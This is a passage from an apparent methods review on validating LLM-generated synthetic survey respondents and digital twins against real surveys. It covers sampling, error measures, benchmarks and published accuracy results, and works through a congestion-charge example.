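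Interviews are expensive. Participants received $60 for the first session and $30 for the second. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people completed the first session and 1,052 the second, so these payments total about $119,000, before bonuses and the firm's own fees. The firm recruited from an opt-in panel with quotas, which does not produce a probability sample, and it missed some of the quotas. Only 2.3 percent of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 percent, and 35.3 percent were Democrats, against a target of 27.0 percent. Anyone who builds a national population from these twins has to weight them, and each of the roughly 24 people without a high school diploma would count as between four and five people.

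The privacy problem is also at its worst here, because a life story can identify someone even without a name. Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the procedure with their ethics board. They replaced names with pseudonyms, warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and promised to honour requests for deletion for 25 years. They have not released the interviews or the twins made from them. This protects the participants, but Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, object that outsiders cannot fully judge the results without the transcripts. (Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.)

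Long questionnaires are easier to share. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four waves, taking an average of 2.42 hours per person. The questions covered personality, mental abilities, economic preferences and shopping choices. Each twin is an LLM with all of one person's answers in its prompt, about 128,000 characters.

Two newer projects reuse existing data instead of collecting their own. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins from socio-economic surveys, and *InterviewSim* (2026) uses publicly available interviews. Such interviews are better suited to simulating particular people than a city, because the people who give them are not a representative sample of its residents. Agreeing to be interviewed also does not imply consent to be simulated.

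### Does more detail help?

Giving an LLM a list of a respondent's demographic attributes does little to help it predict their survey answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) took US respondents from the World Values Survey and described each to an LLM by up to eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion. They asked 31 survey questions with this persona and again without it. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's real answer 37.0 percent of the time without the persona and 36.6 percent with it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.1 and 39.8 percent. Random guessing would match 27.3 percent of the time.

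Personas did change which people the models got right. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that such shifts could mislead anyone comparing subgroups. The warning is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the biggest shifts were mostly in tiny groups, one of which consisted of four farm owners.

Both models are small, and one dates from 2023, but Park and colleagues found much the same with Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographics, it matched 60.4 percent of people's GSS answers, while always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent. It did no better with a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, matching 59.7 percent.

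Anthis and colleagues suggest why demographic prompts can go wrong. A phrase like "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" steers the model towards texts about ethnicity as well as texts by such men, and training the model to please its users may favour answers that a typical member of the group would like. A simpler reason is that people of the same age, sex and education disagree about most things.

A simulation may still need personas. A hundred identical agents who all gave the most common answer would score about as well as the demographic ones on this measure, but they would have no differences of opinion to discuss. The effect of personas on group results also varies. When Zhang and colleagues removed the personas from their simulation of US consumer confidence, the average error rose from 1.36 to 3.48 index points. When they gave all the firms in a simulation of manufacturing the same persona,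 the error in the predicted monthly changes barely changed.

Large amounts of real information about a person help. Park and colleagues' twins matched 69.4 percent of participants' GSS answers when the prompt contained a two-hour interview, 69.3 percent when it contained the person's other survey answers instead, and 72.8 percent when it contained both. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. With a random 80 percent of each transcript deleted, the interview twins still matched 67.1 percent. That suggests a much shorter interview might be enough, although random deletion leaves fragments from the whole two hours, and a 25-minute interview would have to skip topics.

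Garzón and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about attitudes to retirement. They built two agents for each person, one from seven demographic attributes and one from about 175 survey answers. The demographic agents' answers clustered around the average, and they made too few mistakes and gave too few "don't know" replies on questions of financial knowledge. The agents built from survey answers had the same faults to a lesser degree.

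Peng and colleagues found much less encouraging results. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and compared their answers with those of their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Agents given only demographics scored 0.746, and an LLM given no information about the person scored 0.734. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but their answers still correlated only weakly with the real ones, at 0.197 on average, against 0.145 for the demographic agents.

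The most likely explanation for the difference is how closely the information in the prompt relates to the question. Park and colleagues predicted GSS answers from other GSS answers, and Garzón's team used a survey about ageing and finances to predict attitudes to retirement. Peng's team, by contrast, used personality tests and pricing questions to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations. Park's twins had the same limit, since neither interviews nor surveys improved their predictions of what people did in the economic games. For the congestion charge, ten questions about driving, household budgets and trust in the council may therefore be more useful than 279 about personality. Nobody has tested that trade-off directly, though it would be cheap to do.

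### Checking the population before the debate starts

The final check on a population has to look at combinations of attributes. In the IPF example, all the totals were right, yet each of the four cells was off by 5.3 people. About 11 of the 100 agents would have to move to a different cell to match the real city. This number is half the sum of the absolute differences between the population's cell counts and the real ones. To find such an error, the researcher needs a real table that combines the attributes, preferably one not used in the fitting.

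Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible, because five attributes with four categories each make 1,024 cells, more than most simulations have agents. It is more practical to check all the pairs, and then the few larger combinations that matter for the question. For the congestion charge, those would include car ownership by income and district. The human table also has sampling error. A cell holding 2 percent of a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of nearly one percentage point either way.

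The researcher should run this check on the drawn agents as well as on the fitted table. If the table calls for 10.4 young graduates per 100 adults, a random draw of 100 agents can easily contain 7 or 14.

A population that passes all these checks may still hold the wrong opinions. Taday Morocho and colleagues based their personas on real respondents, so the attributes they used appeared in the same combinations as in the survey. The models still gave the wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Before letting the agents talk, the researcher has to ask them about the congestion charge and compare their answers with real residents' answers.

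## Measuring the gap between simulated and surveyed opinion

A close match between the agents' answers and a survey of real residents is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate if the survey is poor or its results were in the model's training data. The choice of measure also matters, because two sets of answers can have the same average even when opinions are distributed very differently.

### Choosing the survey

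The best benchmark is a probability survey that publishes its exact questionnaire, its weights and one record per respondent. Published totals are enough to compare the share of people who give each answer, but usually not to find out how opinion varies with income.

The agents should get the same question as the survey respondents, including the answer labels. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two small open models with the European Social Survey, a probability survey, on 42 questions in 30 countries. Human respondents saw a card with labelled answers, but for 39 of the questions the models saw only a range of numbers, such as 0–10. In the main test, the model ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, and on 10 of these the numbers ran against the direction of the question. Labelling both ends of the scale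 in words largely removed the problem. A researcher who hadn't seen the original questionnaire might have concluded that the model knew too little about Europe.

In the survey, each answer's share is the sum of the weights of the people who chose it, divided by the sum of all weights. If the researcher drew the agents in proportion to those weights, each agent counts once.

Even an excellent survey gets responses from few of the people it selects. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 92 percent of the panel members sampled in August 2026 responded, but the response rate was 3 percent after accounting for everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. The margin of error for the 5,166 respondents was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of that size. Neither margin accounts for any difference in opinion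 between people who join panels and people who don't.

A worse problem with opt-in panels is that some respondents answer carelessly or lie to collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18 percent failed at least one of four such trap questions. The order of the answers also affected the results, with 43 percent saying undocumented immigrants "should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when that option came first and 34 percent when it came second. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut that difference from nine points to four.

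Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, so they distort estimates for those groups more than for the whole sample. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling says that opt-in polls can match probability polls on the opinion of all adults, but warns about their estimates for young adults and for rare behaviours. An opt-in survey might therefore be adequate for checking overall support for the charge but misleading for support among the under-30s.

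Some respondents may also be chatbots, which would pull the "human" answers towards those of an LLM and make the simulation look better than it is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, who showed in 2025 that a chatbot could pass as a respondent, objects that outsiders cannot check the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the case for alarm is overstated. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.

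### Why the test questions should be new

LLMs learn from text that includes many published polls. On an old question, a model may repeat the published percentages, so a match doesn't show how well it would predict answers to a new one. Researchers disagree about how much this explains the models' success at matching surveys. A researcher can avoid the problem by testing the model with web search switched off, on questions whose results are unpublished or newer than its training data.

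The survey's topic should be new as well as its date, since last month's presidential approval predicts this month's well. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested approval of Donald Trump, voting intention for Congress and a novel question about housing and zoning. The approval figure was off by about four points, but accuracy fell quickly beyond the overall approval and voting figures. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has an interest in that result. Letting outsiders choose the questions is fairer. For another Verasight report, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, then put those questions to 2,000 adults and a matched synthetic sample. Peng and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they tested digital twins on 19 new studies.

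Election forecasts can be checked against actual results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the two-party margin in 14 races. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the typical error was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for same-day polling averages.

### One question, several measures

Suppose the survey and the agents give these answers about the congestion charge:

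| | 1: Strongly oppose | 2: Oppose | 3: Neither | 4: Support | 5: Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, percent | 10 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Agents, percent | 2 | 22 | 36 | 39 | 1 |
| Difference, points | 8 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Residents, running total | 10 | 35 | 55 | 85 | 100 |
| Agents, running total | 2 | 24 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Difference in running totals | 8 | 11 | 5 | 14 | 0 |

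A quarter of the residents feel strongly about the charge, but only 3 percent of the agents do. Comparing only the means would have shown no gap, because both are 3.15.

In the formulas below, pₖ is the share of residents who choose answer k, qₖ is the share of agents who do, and K is the number of possible answers.

The mean absolute error per option is the average gap between the two shares:

mean absolute error = (1/K) × Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = (8 + 3 + 16 + 9 + 14)/5 = 10 points

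Total variation distance is half the sum of the same gaps:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ| = 0.25

A total variation distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the agents would have to change their answers to match the residents. This makes total variation easier to compare across questions than the mean absolute error, which shrinks as the number of options grows. On a yes/no question, a distance of 0.25 means an error of 25 percentage points per option.

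Total variation treats every wrong answer alike, so moving an agent from "support" to "strongly support" counts as much as moving it to "strongly oppose". The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the answers have to move. For a scale with equal steps, it adds up the differences between the running totals, Pₖ and Qₖ:

Wasserstein distance = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| = 0.08 + 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.38

On average, an agent would have to move 0.38 of a step along the scale.

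The variance ratio compares the spread of the agents' answers with that of the residents'. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, Σ pₖ × (k − mean)², which is 0.71 for the agents and 1.53 for the residents, so the ratio is 0.46. Many studies instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the variance ratio, or 0.68 here. It helps to check which ratio a study uses, because the same gap looks smaller when measured in standard deviations.

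A low ratio is not peculiar to LLMs. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, trained conventional statistical models on Europeans' answers about AI and used them to predict the answers of other respondents. The average predictions were almost exactly right, but their standard deviation was only about half that of the real answers. The reason is that total variance has two parts:

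total variance = variance between the averages of different kinds of people + average variance among people of the same kind

A model that minimises squared error predicts the average answer for each kind of person, so it reproduces the differences between kinds of people but not the differences within each kind. That is fine for prediction, but a simulated debate also needs people of the same age, job and income who disagree. More spread does not guarantee better answers, however. On one index, answers from the LLM Grok 4.1 Fast had 1.33 times the standard deviation of the real answers, and their average was too low.

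### Groups, relationships and changes

Subgroup error is the gap between simulated and human answers within one group. Suppose 60 percent of residents live in the suburbs, where 35 percent support the charge, and the rest live in the centre, where 60 percent do. Overall support is 45 percent. If 25 percent of suburban agents and 75 percent of central agents support it, the simulation also gets 45 percent overall, but the subgroup errors are 10 and 15 points, and the gap between suburb and centre is 50 points instead of 25. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate subgroup differences.

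The researcher can also check whether opinions are related to other traits as they are among people. This means calculating the same correlation, or fitting the same regression, in both sets of data. A regression of support on income, for example, estimates how much support changes with each extra €1,000 of income. With a single predictor, that slope is

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of support / standard deviation of income)

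If the agents match the residents in income and in the correlation between income and support, but have only 0.68 of the spread in support, the slope of support on income will be about a third too small. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* compared synthetic responses with the American National Election Studies in this way, checking correlations as well as means and variances.

Correlations are easy to inflate by mistake. In Wang's main test, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.82 when all 42 questions were pooled, but the median correlation for individual questions was 0.44. The pooled figure was high because the questions used scales of different lengths. A question scored from 0 to 10 tends to have a higher average than one scored from 1 to 4, in both survey and simulated answers, so the pooled correlation can be high even if the model captures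 no differences between countries.

For a policy claim, the researcher has to compare the change in simulated opinion with the change in surveyed opinion. If a leaflet raises support from 40 to 57 percent among agents and from 45 to 50 percent among residents, the simulation overestimates the leaflet's effect by 17 − 5 = 12 percentage points. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that making simulated data more realistic did not make the estimated effects of interventions more accurate.

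D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that the measure should suit the intended use, and that several measures should not be combined into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Their results support this. Of the four LLMs they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individual respondents, but GPT-4.1 mini came closer to the overall distribution on two of the three indices. A referendum forecast depends most on the share in favour, which in the worked example is 40 percent among the agents and 45 percent among the residents. The missing strong opinions would be a much more serious fault in a study of polarisation.

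### How small an error is small enough?

Sampling error can create a gap between simulated and surveyed opinion even when the simulation is accurate. In a simple random sample of 1,000, the 30 percent share of residents who chose "support" has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. Even if the simulated shares exactly matched those of the whole city, their total variation distance from the survey results would average about 0.02 for 1,000 respondents and about 0.08 for a subgroup of 100. The distance of 0.25 in the example is far too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

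A researcher with individual records can find the limit that survey noise sets on any measure of agreement by splitting the survey into random halves and comparing them. When Wang did this, the country averages from the two halves had a median correlation of 0.98, so survey noise could not explain the model's 0.44. The simulation needs the same check, because the correlation for each question differed by a median of 0.06 between two runs with the same setup. A smaller improvement from a new prompt may therefore be luck.

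For individual answers, a useful benchmark is how often people give the same answer when asked again. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins matched 69.4 percent of participants' answers, which is 87 percent of the 79.5 percent that participants matched themselves. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent, so the twins closed only half the gap between that simple guess and participants' own consistency.

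A good predictor can exceed a person's self-agreement, the rate at which they repeat their own answers, although self-agreement is often called a ceiling. Someone who says yes at random 80 percent of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a simulated twin that always says yes will be right 80 percent of the time. Self-agreement also applies only to individual answers, since overall percentages can stay the same when many people change their minds in opposite directions.

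Comparing a simulation with a simple baseline shows whether the LLM improves accuracy. In the suburb and centre example, giving both groups the city average of 45 percent produces errors of 10 and 15 points, the same as the simulation, which exaggerated the difference between the groups. Wang's baseline predicted each country's average from those of its neighbours, without an LLM. Its median error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.180 for the LLM.

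Conventional statistical models are a tougher baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored LLMs and a copula on a questionnaire that 263 people had answered. A copula is a statistical model that reproduces the distributions of answers and the relationships between them. A held-out group of real people scored 0.825, and the copula scored 0.936. When fitted to only 163 of the people, the copula scored 0.824. A baseline, like a simulation, should therefore be tested on data that wasn't used to build it. Statistical models like this need human answers, which an LLM may not, so an LLM that scores lower may still be useful where no survey exists.

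A few interviews may be the most practical baseline. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, 2025) suggests that even a small, skewed sample of real respondents may be more reliable than LLM data. In the worked example, a random sample of ten residents would have an average total variation distance of about 0.24 from the true distribution, almost the same as the agents' 0.25. However, the sample's mean would typically be off by about 0.3 points, while the agents' mean was correct.

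### Ready-made test sets

Two public benchmarks save researchers from assembling all this themselves. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, introduced SSDataBench, which tests whether generated data reproduce five types of statistical pattern:

- the distribution of a single variable, such as income;
- the association between two variables, such as education and income;
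- the prediction of an outcome from several variables at once;
- the distribution of life-event sequences, such as finishing school, marrying and having a child;
- the association between those sequences and other traits, such as parents' education.

The human data come from four surveys that follow the same people over time and three that do not, including the General Social Survey. Xie and colleagues tested 15 LLMs and found that they tended to reduce varied lives to a few simple types. The benchmark is valuable because it tests relationships as well as single questions, but attitudes are only one of its six subject areas, so it is a better check on an artificial population than on that population's opinions.

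Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, concentrate on the distribution of answers. They combined 20 datasets, covering opinions, moral dilemmas and economic choices among people in more than 130 countries. One set of 7,167 test cases asks the model about each dataset's participants as a whole. Another set of 6,343 asks about groups who share one attribute, such as age or religion, and uses questions on which those groups differ. The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

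score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance)

A model scores 100 for a perfect match and 0 if it does no better than the uniform guess. The best of the 45 models, the now outdated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

In the congestion charge example, the uniform guess puts 20 percent on each answer and has a distance of 0.15, so the agents would score 100 × (1 − 0.25/0.15) = −67. They match the mean exactly but do worse than a guess that uses no information about the city. SimBench instead divides by the average distance of the uniform guess across all the questions in a dataset, because the formula would divide by zero on a question where human answers are uniform. If that average were 0.30, the same agents would score +17. A score for one question therefore depends partly on the other questions in its dataset.

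Hu and colleagues acknowledge that models' training data may have included some of the test data, but argue that asking for whole distributions largely reduces the risk. That is doubtful for opinion polls, since pollsters publish those distributions. SimBench also has chat models state the percentages directly, without simulating individual respondents. A high score would show that a model can predict how a group answers, but a researcher would still have to check whether 100 agents, each with its own persona, produce the same distribution.

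## How closely simulated answers have matched real surveys

Pew Research Center compared synthetic respondents with real members of its large probability panel, whose answers it already had. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published on 30 September 2026, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues concluded that synthetic surveys "do a poor job of estimating the public mood". The errors were especially bad for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

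The synthetic respondents were digital twins of real panelists. Pew gave an LLM each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers and asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). Because each twin had a real counterpart in the panel, the errors came from how the model answered, not from a wrong mix of ages, races or parties.

The twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and also made some answers look nearly universal. The second fault may be worse for a simulated debate, because agents who all agree at the start have little to argue about. Chapekis and colleagues also examined "timely and topical" questions, the twins' certainty and factual knowledge, and how the results changed with the AI model. Their conclusions therefore apply to the models they ran, not to LLMs in general.

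Pew has a stake in the answer because its reputation depends on interviewing people. Two days before the report came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. But other researchers have also found serious errors in simulated answers, although they disagree about one of Pew's main findings.

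### Too different, or too alike?

Wang and colleagues found that models make groups look more alike than they are. They tested eleven open-weight models on two surveys of Americans. One was a Pew survey on economic inequality (1,000 respondents, 63 questions), and the other was an international survey on national identity (1,513 respondents, 27 questions). They also ran GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew data. Verasight likewise found, in its test on the 2026 Senate elections, that synthetic respondents understated most group differences.

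How a program extracts answers may account for part of this disagreement. Suppose an LLM correctly estimates the chance of supporting the congestion charge at 40 percent for a suburban driver and 60 percent for someone who lives in the centre. If the program records the most likely answer for every twin, no suburban driver supports the charge and everyone in the centre does, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the program averages the probabilities instead, the gap stays at 20 points.

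Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities, and Verasight also extracted a probability for each vote. Pew's twins filled in questionnaires, so they had to give a definite answer to each question. The same model could therefore look too extreme in one test and too bland in another.

Agents in a debate also need definite opinions, so a multi-agent simulation risks the exaggeration that Pew found. The researcher can avoid adding to it by drawing each agent's initial opinion at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example, about 40 percent of the drivers would then start as supporters.

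The procedure can't be the whole explanation, however, because Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that the same three models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

### Less accurate than the survey average

Ratto's study, posted in December 2026, tested three leading LLMs against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, with questions on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Ratto gave the models personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment, and compared their answers with those of the same groups in the surveys. The models did worse than a method that gave every group the survey's average answer.

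This can happen even when a model correctly reproduces the difference between groups. Suppose 42 percent of suburban residents and 49.5 percent of central residents support the congestion charge, for an average of 45 percent. Using that average for both groups produces errors of 3 and 4.5 points. A model that answers 52 and 59.5 percent gets the difference right but is 10 points too high for each group. Ratto's models also had trouble with the differences. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

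The comparison favours the survey average in one respect, because a researcher with no human data can't calculate it. But anyone with a survey of the city, even one too small to break down by income, would get a better estimate for low-income residents from its average than from Ratto's models.

Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Verasight cites research from 2023 that had already found LLMs more accurate for majority groups, especially white people. Disadvantage may not fully explain the pattern, given Pew's result for Republicans.

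It is less clear which kinds of group difference models preserve. Ratto found that on specific questions, models erased differences in access to services and other parts of people's experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Wang and colleagues found that models preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The two results may be compatible, because a model can use a person's income to guess whether they have savings, but income is much less useful for guessing whether a clinic turned them away. Wang and colleagues also gave the models eight of each person's earlier answers, which may have included clues about their finances.

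They then shuffled the demographic profiles in the prompts to test whether the group differences in the simulated answers came from those earlier answers or from the profiles. In the congestion charge example, the electrician's earlier answers might be paired with the profile of a student who lives in the centre. They grouped the model's replies first by each person's real profile and then by the profile in the prompt. More of the group differences appeared when they grouped by the profile in the prompt, so the differences depended more on that profile than on the person's earlier answers.

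A synthetic panel with this fault can still reproduce known differences between groups, which is a common validation test. It might correctly show that drivers are less keen on the charge than cyclists, but still misrepresent a driver who supports it. Wang and colleagues found the worst errors in comparisons by religious affiliation and ethnic origin, and these errors persisted in the larger models.

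Labels matter just as much in comparisons between countries. In the earlier comparison with the European Social Survey, Wang found that the match in national averages came mainly from the country name in the prompt, and that details about individual respondents contributed little.

### Good averages, poor detail

Researchers saw early on that LLMs could reproduce averages better than they could reproduce other features of survey data. According to Verasight, the Americans that Argyle and colleagues simulated with GPT-3 made the same vote choice as their human counterparts about 90 percent of the time. That was impressive in 2022, but the prompt named each person's party, and the elections had already happened.

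In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate social and political groups on the "feeling thermometers" of the American National Election Studies, which measure how warmly people feel about a group. The average ratings were very similar to those of human respondents. However, the synthetic answers varied less than the human ones, and regressions of the ratings on demographic traits often supported different conclusions than the human data did. The same prompt also produced different results over a three-month period.

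Other researchers have often cited this study as evidence that LLMs can simulate survey answers. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that its results were cautionary, since the model reproduced overall opinion but not the links between people's traits and their views. It also did worse when the prompt left out party and ideology. Both models are now obsolete, but later tests have shown similar faults.

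In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, for example, GPT-5.4's averages on 27 questions from the World Values Survey were off by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the five-answer example from the previous section, where residents' opinions had a standard deviation of 1.24, an error of that size could move the mean by half a step, from 3.15 to about 3.65. The model did better on ethical norms than on immigration. On the question of whether immigration gives poor people a better living, the human average was 1.48 and the simulated average was 2.00, the highest possible answer in the survey's usual coding, so practically every simulated respondent agreed. The answer patterns of simulated respondents overlapped with those of their real counterparts only about 40 percent of the time.

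Models also reproduced variety poorly on the two public benchmarks, SSDataBench and SimBench. The best score on SimBench was 40.8. If a uniform guess were 0.30 away from the human answers in total variation distance, that score would correspond to a distance of about 0.18, meaning about 18 in every 100 simulated people would need a different answer to match the human distribution.

SimBench also found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, improved results on questions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided. This is a problem for simulating public debates, which are mostly about divisive questions. Models also had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups.

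Simulated answers also match surveys less closely on newer questions. Verasight's digital twins came within 2.1 points on Donald Trump's approval rating but were up to 12.8 points off on newer questions. Its early synthetic samples were about four points off on Trump's approval, but their average error for subgroups was more than ten points. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, an attempt to improve the method with GPT-5 and more personal data still missed opinion on an immigration question by 11.3 points.

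Verasight's results sometimes got worse when the prompt included more information about each person. In a conventional statistical model, the data determine how much weight to give a person's age or voting history. Nobody has fitted the LLM to the relationship between those traits and the survey answers, so an additional fact in the prompt may shift its answer too far or in the wrong direction. Morris and Leff later found that synthetic samples failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions.

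### Three scores for the same twins

Digital twins have produced the most encouraging results and also some of the most discouraging. Park and colleagues first reported that their interview-based twins replicated people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The figure is 87 percent in the newer version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5. For the public dataset Twin-2K-500, the corresponding figure was 88 percent, based on a raw accuracy of about 72 percent. But when Peng and colleagues tested twins from the same dataset in 19 new studies, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2 on average.

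Those figures can all be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose six residents rate the congestion charge from 1 to 5 and answer 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Two weeks later, the same residents answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3. One set of twins answers 3 for every resident. Another set ranks the residents in the same order as their first answers but rates the charge one point too high each time, with answers of 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

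Raw accuracy here is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to 4, the largest possible error. Relative accuracy is raw accuracy divided by how accurately the residents reproduce their own answers when asked again. The correlation measures whether people who give higher ratings have twins that also give higher ratings.

| | Raw accuracy | Relative accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, asked again | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
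| Twins that always answer 3 | 0.83 | 0.95 | none |
| Twins that are one step too high | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The twins that always answer 3 give no information about any individual, but a researcher could truthfully report that they are 95 percent as accurate as the residents themselves. The twins that rank everyone perfectly score worse on both accuracy measures. The first set is more useful for forecasting average support. A study of who persuades whom needs the second set, though a researcher would have to correct its ratings first.

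High relative accuracy therefore means little without a baseline. Peng and colleagues' twins scored only 0.014 higher than an LLM that knew nothing about the person. Their correlation of 0.197, when squared, implies that the twins' answers accounted for about 4 percent of the variance between people on a typical outcome.

Some of that weakness could come from random error in the humans' own answers. Classical test theory, which *Answering the persona, not the person* summarises, treats each answer as a stable true score plus random error. Under this theory, even perfect predictions of someone's true score can't correlate with their answers above the square root of the retest correlation. For the six residents, whose retest correlation was 0.59, that limit is about 0.77. Even if the retest correlation were only 0.25, the limit would be 0.5, so random human error is unlikely to explain a correlation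 of 0.2.

Peng and colleagues' tasks, on subjects such as creativity, privacy, fairness and luxury goods, were also further from the information in the twins' prompts than Park and colleagues' survey questions were. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier system with a similar limitation. It predicted answers missing from a survey well, but did less well on questions that nobody had asked before. Researchers simulating reactions to a new policy usually need to predict answers to new questions, which is harder.

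Peng and colleagues call the twins "funhouse mirrors" and examined five ways in which they distort people. Scimex lists these in its news summary of the study, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Even with personal data, the twins were not individual enough and tended to answer like an average member of a group. They were more accurate for people with high education and income. They were also too rational, and more optimistic than real people about technology and human behaviour. In a debate about the congestion charge, such twins might trust the cameras, believe the council's revenue forecast and work out the cheapest route to work, while real residents may do none of these things.

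The personal data still helped a little. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, writes that the twins do not yet replicate the people they are modeled on.

A researcher can check for one of these distortions without a twin for every resident. Simulated people with a given persona should disagree about the charge roughly as often as real people with that persona do. *Answering the persona, not the person* treats this as a requirement for any synthetic sample: the persona should predict a simulated answer no better than it predicts a human one. A sample that fails this test has replaced individuals with types, though a sample that passes can still be wrong in other ways.

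### Where the models did well

LLMs have done much better at predicting the results of experiments. In the 2024 manuscript by Hewitt and colleagues, the source of the 91 percent score cited earlier, GPT-4 received a demographic profile, the text participants saw and the question they answered. The researchers averaged the simulated answers for each version of the text and used the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects from 70 experiments, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 before the adjustment for measurement error. It was 0.90 for experiments whose results were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended. Ashokkumar and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

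That is impressive, and data leakage can't easily explain it. It is consistent with the poor results for opinions, because a constant error cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from another. If simulated residents are always ten points too favourable to the charge, the estimated effect of a leaflet can still be exactly right.

A model's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still get the size of the effects wrong. If three leaflets raise support by 1, 3 and 5 points, predictions of 2, 6 and 10 points correlate perfectly with the real effects. The council could rely on the model to choose the best leaflet, but it would expect twice the actual benefit.

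Simulated answers have also closely matched surveys on some opinion questions. A 2025 comparison with a probability survey in Chile generated 189,696 synthetic profiles, using 128 combinations of prompt, model and question. On questions about trust, accuracy exceeded 0.90, as did a score that penalises a model for missing an answer or giving it too often. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick performed about equally well, and the match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. Such high scores are easiest to reach when most people agree. If 92 percent distrust an institution, a model that always answers "distrust" is right 92 percent of the time. Results on trust questions might therefore be a better guide to how well models simulate consensus than to how well they simulate opinion on a divisive local charge.

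Simulations have also produced good results in consumer research. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites an evaluation on 57 consumer surveys in which GPT-4o's correlation with human answers reached 90.2 percent of the maximum that noise in those answers allows, a measure called "correlation attainment". The model replied in its own words, and the method then converted each reply into a rating. This approach, which avoids making the model pick a number, may also be useful for opinion surveys.

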